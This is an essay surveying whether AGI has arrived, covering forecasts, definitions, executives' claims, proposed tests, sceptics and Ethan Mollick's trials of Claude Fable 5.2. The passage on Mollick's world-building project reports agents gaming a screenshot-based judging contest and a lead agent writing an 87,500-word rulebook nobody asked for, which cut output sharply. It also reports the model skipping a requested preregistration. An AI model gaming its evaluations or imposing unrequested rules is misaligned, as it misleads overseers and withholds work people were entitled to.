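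Other forecasts were too bold. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight." More than half a century later, a chatbot can do only two things from that list, read Shakespeare and tell a joke. By 2006 opinion had become more skeptical. At a conference for the field's 50th anniversary, 41% of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

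The errors run in both directions, so adding or subtracting a decade can't correct a forecast. Müller and Bostrom's median forecast was about 27 years ahead, close to the 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found most common.

In these few examples, people underestimated machines' progress on particular tests and overestimated their progress towards doing everything a person does. We would expect this if machines can pass tests of general ability without having all of that ability.

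### What people mean by AGI

Much of the gap between dates comes from differing definitions of AGI. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes how a group of researchers settled on the term "AGI" in 2002. By then "AI" covered everything from chess programs to spam filters, so they wanted a name for machines with general ability. The term originally distinguished such machines from narrow AI by the breadth of their abilities. A physicist, Mark Gubrud, had used it in 1997, but hardly anyone had noticed.

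The meaning of AGI has since changed in two ways. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* explains that early definitions included physical tasks such as making coffee or fixing a car, and that most of the field dropped these as robotics fell behind computing. That made AGI easier to reach. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes how many people meanwhile began to use the term for machines that far exceed humans, which made AGI harder to reach.

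*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, uses the term "AGI" very broadly. Its first stage, "competent AGI", carries out related tasks over several days, but only within a specific domain and under close supervision. Most definitions would call a system confined to one domain narrow, so Forrester can say that AGI has arrived and someone else can call the same system narrow without either being factually wrong.

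An article on 虎嗅网 lists four working definitions of AGI. OpenAI's is based on economic value, Chollet's on learning efficiency, DeepMind's on a profile of mental abilities, and Anthropic's on the acceleration of research. The article argues that the disagreement over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI proves it isn't, because the arrival of real AGI would end the dispute. That doesn't follow, because people with different definitions could keep disagreeing about any system that didn't beat everyone at everything.

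### The claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 by welcoming reporters to the AGI era. When one asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that the term no longer had a role in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission or a spiritual concept, according to 虎嗅网. Mondaq's *Special Edition* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". But in an interview that AGI Society cites, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

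He was also vague about the date. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, he says that the era is beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports his view that people looking back in a couple of years will date the creation of AGI to about this time.

In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads this as a claim about history. The first smartphone lacked most features of today's phones but still began the smartphone era. That reading is fair, but a claim that fits three successive models equally well is hard to test. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI", which could describe either an early general system or the last stage before one.

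Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, declared in a post three days after Astra's launch that AGI had arrived, according to Revell (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. In the same post, he mentioned that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more were coming. He had already declared AGI once that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Shortly before the second declaration, and possibly after the first, he had called the term effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*.

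Huang profits if people believe that buying more chips produces AGI. He could still be right, but he gave no definition or evidence, so his statement adds almost nothing to Astra's test results.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has a better argument. He and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that general AI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. As Musser explains Agüera y Arcas's reasoning, predicting the next word is a single task, but doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. He also distinguishes breadth from skill, since the first large language models were general even though they could barely construct an argument, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow.

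He works for an AI company too, but he adopted this view years before Astra, and it doesn't depend on any product. If he is right, the narrow stage is already over, and most people didn't notice when it ended.

It is doubtful that a model can do everything people can ask it to do. Musser notes that language is a separate faculty in people, and that someone who loses it through brain damage may still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from other abilities so cleanly. But GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories despite its excellent command of language, so some abilities evidently don't come with language.

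Some academics have also claimed that AI has reached human-level intelligence. Briggs rejects the claim in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* and cites an essay by the philosopher Edward Feser, who thinks the academics' definition of intelligence is inadequate.

### Astra against the proposed tests

AGI Society responded to Brockman and Huang by comparing Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It noted that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold, and that the field has never agreed on a test.

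| Test | What the system has to do | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game (Turing test) | Converse as a person would | Only from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace test | Originate something that its designers can't account for through its design | Only from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Complete at least eight | One or two, in Marcus's estimate |

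The comparison is most useful for showing where evidence is missing. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the proposed dimensions, and the evidence for two of the oldest tests comes from other models. Some older proposed tests also require a physical body. The coffee test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, and a near-perfect score in mathematics is no evidence that it could.

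The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of general intelligence, and that the "G" in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test". Without a decisive test, it is too easy for enthusiasts to choose the tests that Astra has passed and for sceptics to name an ability that nobody has tested.

### The sceptics

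Gary Marcus has avoided that problem better than most critics by committing to a test in advance. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. According to Business Today, Marcus called Huang's statement "an effort at a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

However, the list sets a very high standard. Hardly any person could write Pulitzer-calibre books or make Nobel-calibre discoveries, as it requires. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* also notes that the list is a proposal, not an accepted standard. A system could fail most of the ten tasks and still be vastly broader than Deep Blue. Astra's low score is therefore a good reason to deny that it is AGI on Marcus's definition, but gives little reason to call it narrow.

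Marcus has a theory to defend, having argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, meaning explicit representations that a program can manipulate. *On Progress Toward AGI*, by the forum user gleem, quotes his first reaction to Astra. Marcus thought it looked like a genuine advance and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds and manipulates such models. If he is right, OpenAI has started to adopt what he considers a missing ingredient of general AI, which would suggest that present work is leading toward it.

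Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who first promoted the idea of AGI, objects to how much today's models consume. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. People don't meet that standard either, so failing it doesn't show that an AI is narrow.

His complaint about cost has some support, though. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098. Human participants received roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for about 2,000 human attempts.

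Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. Yann LeCun would depart further from current systems than any of the others, since he wants a different kind of system.

### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, tested Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he calls the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". By AGI he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. His definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, so a system could meet it and still fall well short of Müller and Bostrom's.

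Companies have concentrated on coding and video, so Mollick tested how general the model was with tasks from other areas. He asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six games, which worked on the first try.

Mollick then told the AI to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped the project before launch, so his assessment covers only the plan.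 虎嗅网 mentions a less successful case, a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

The model's research paper reported that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity didn't rise and fall with registrations, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model responded to every criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything. It also didn't preregister the study, although he had asked it to, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

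Taste was another weak point. Mollick asked for an enjoyable website based on a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game that involved ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he complained.

凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) describes a longer project that went wrong in a stranger way. Agents running the model built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days, but the quality varied and three teams had separately made a whirlwind of animals. Mollick told them to stop building and polish what they had. They turned this into a contest in which other agents judged whether each new version beat the old one on 12 screenshots. Teams soon learned to improve only what appeared in the screenshots. The lead agent banned this and tightened the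 rules, and every later problem led to another rule.

After 12 days the agents had a rulebook of 204 sections and 87,500 words that Mollick had never asked for, and daily output had fallen from hundreds of worlds to about ten. Mollick then had the model set up a second team to act as outside consultants, and their changes brought output back above 30 a day. Many of the original agents had the job of checking the work, but none reported that the checking had become excessive.

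These failures fit an uneven form of general AI better than a bundle of narrow systems, because they show a gap in general judgement that recurs across fields. Fable 5.2 did well in hardware, business planning and scholarship, but made much the same mistake in unrelated projects, adding more when it should have cut or stopped. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended research questions also responded to repeated criticism by adding caveats.

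Mollick's evidence is limited because he chose the tasks and judged most of the results himself, and no person has fully checked the research. He says he can't always tell whether the model or a vague instruction like "polish" caused a failure. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but had to rely on Mollick's honesty, because he couldn't afford to run the model on such tasks. The choice of tasks matters a lot, since thezvi thinks Fable 5.2 won't be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

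### Hassabis's dates

Demis Hassabis doesn't think general AI has arrived, but he has repeatedly moved his predicted date closer. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* traces the changes. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030 or possibly sooner, and he has since settled on 2028 or 2029. The end of his range moved about six years closer in less than a year. If survey respondents revise their views that quickly, a survey can be out of date by the time it is published.

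In April 2026 Hassabis said that AI still lacked continuous learning, reliable memory and consistent reasoning. He said models can solve hard mathematical problems and then make basic logical errors. Part of his growing confidence comes from progress with agents, which he described in May as a practice run for AGI. His view is close to the precursor reading because he expects present systems to lead to general AI, though it only requires today's models to be incomplete, not narrow.

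He has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That aim is respectable, but it gives him a reason to stress the earlier dates in his range. He also runs one of the companies competing to build AGI.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement, according to Faster, Please!'s *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?*. This could happen before any system matches people at most kinds of work, in which case AI would be improving itself before it was fully general.

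The same article describes a small example from Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI at Tesla. He gave an AI agent a basic language model he had built, and the agent cut the model's training time by 18% without his help. Karpathy now works for Anthropic, so he should be better informed about its models but is a less independent source.
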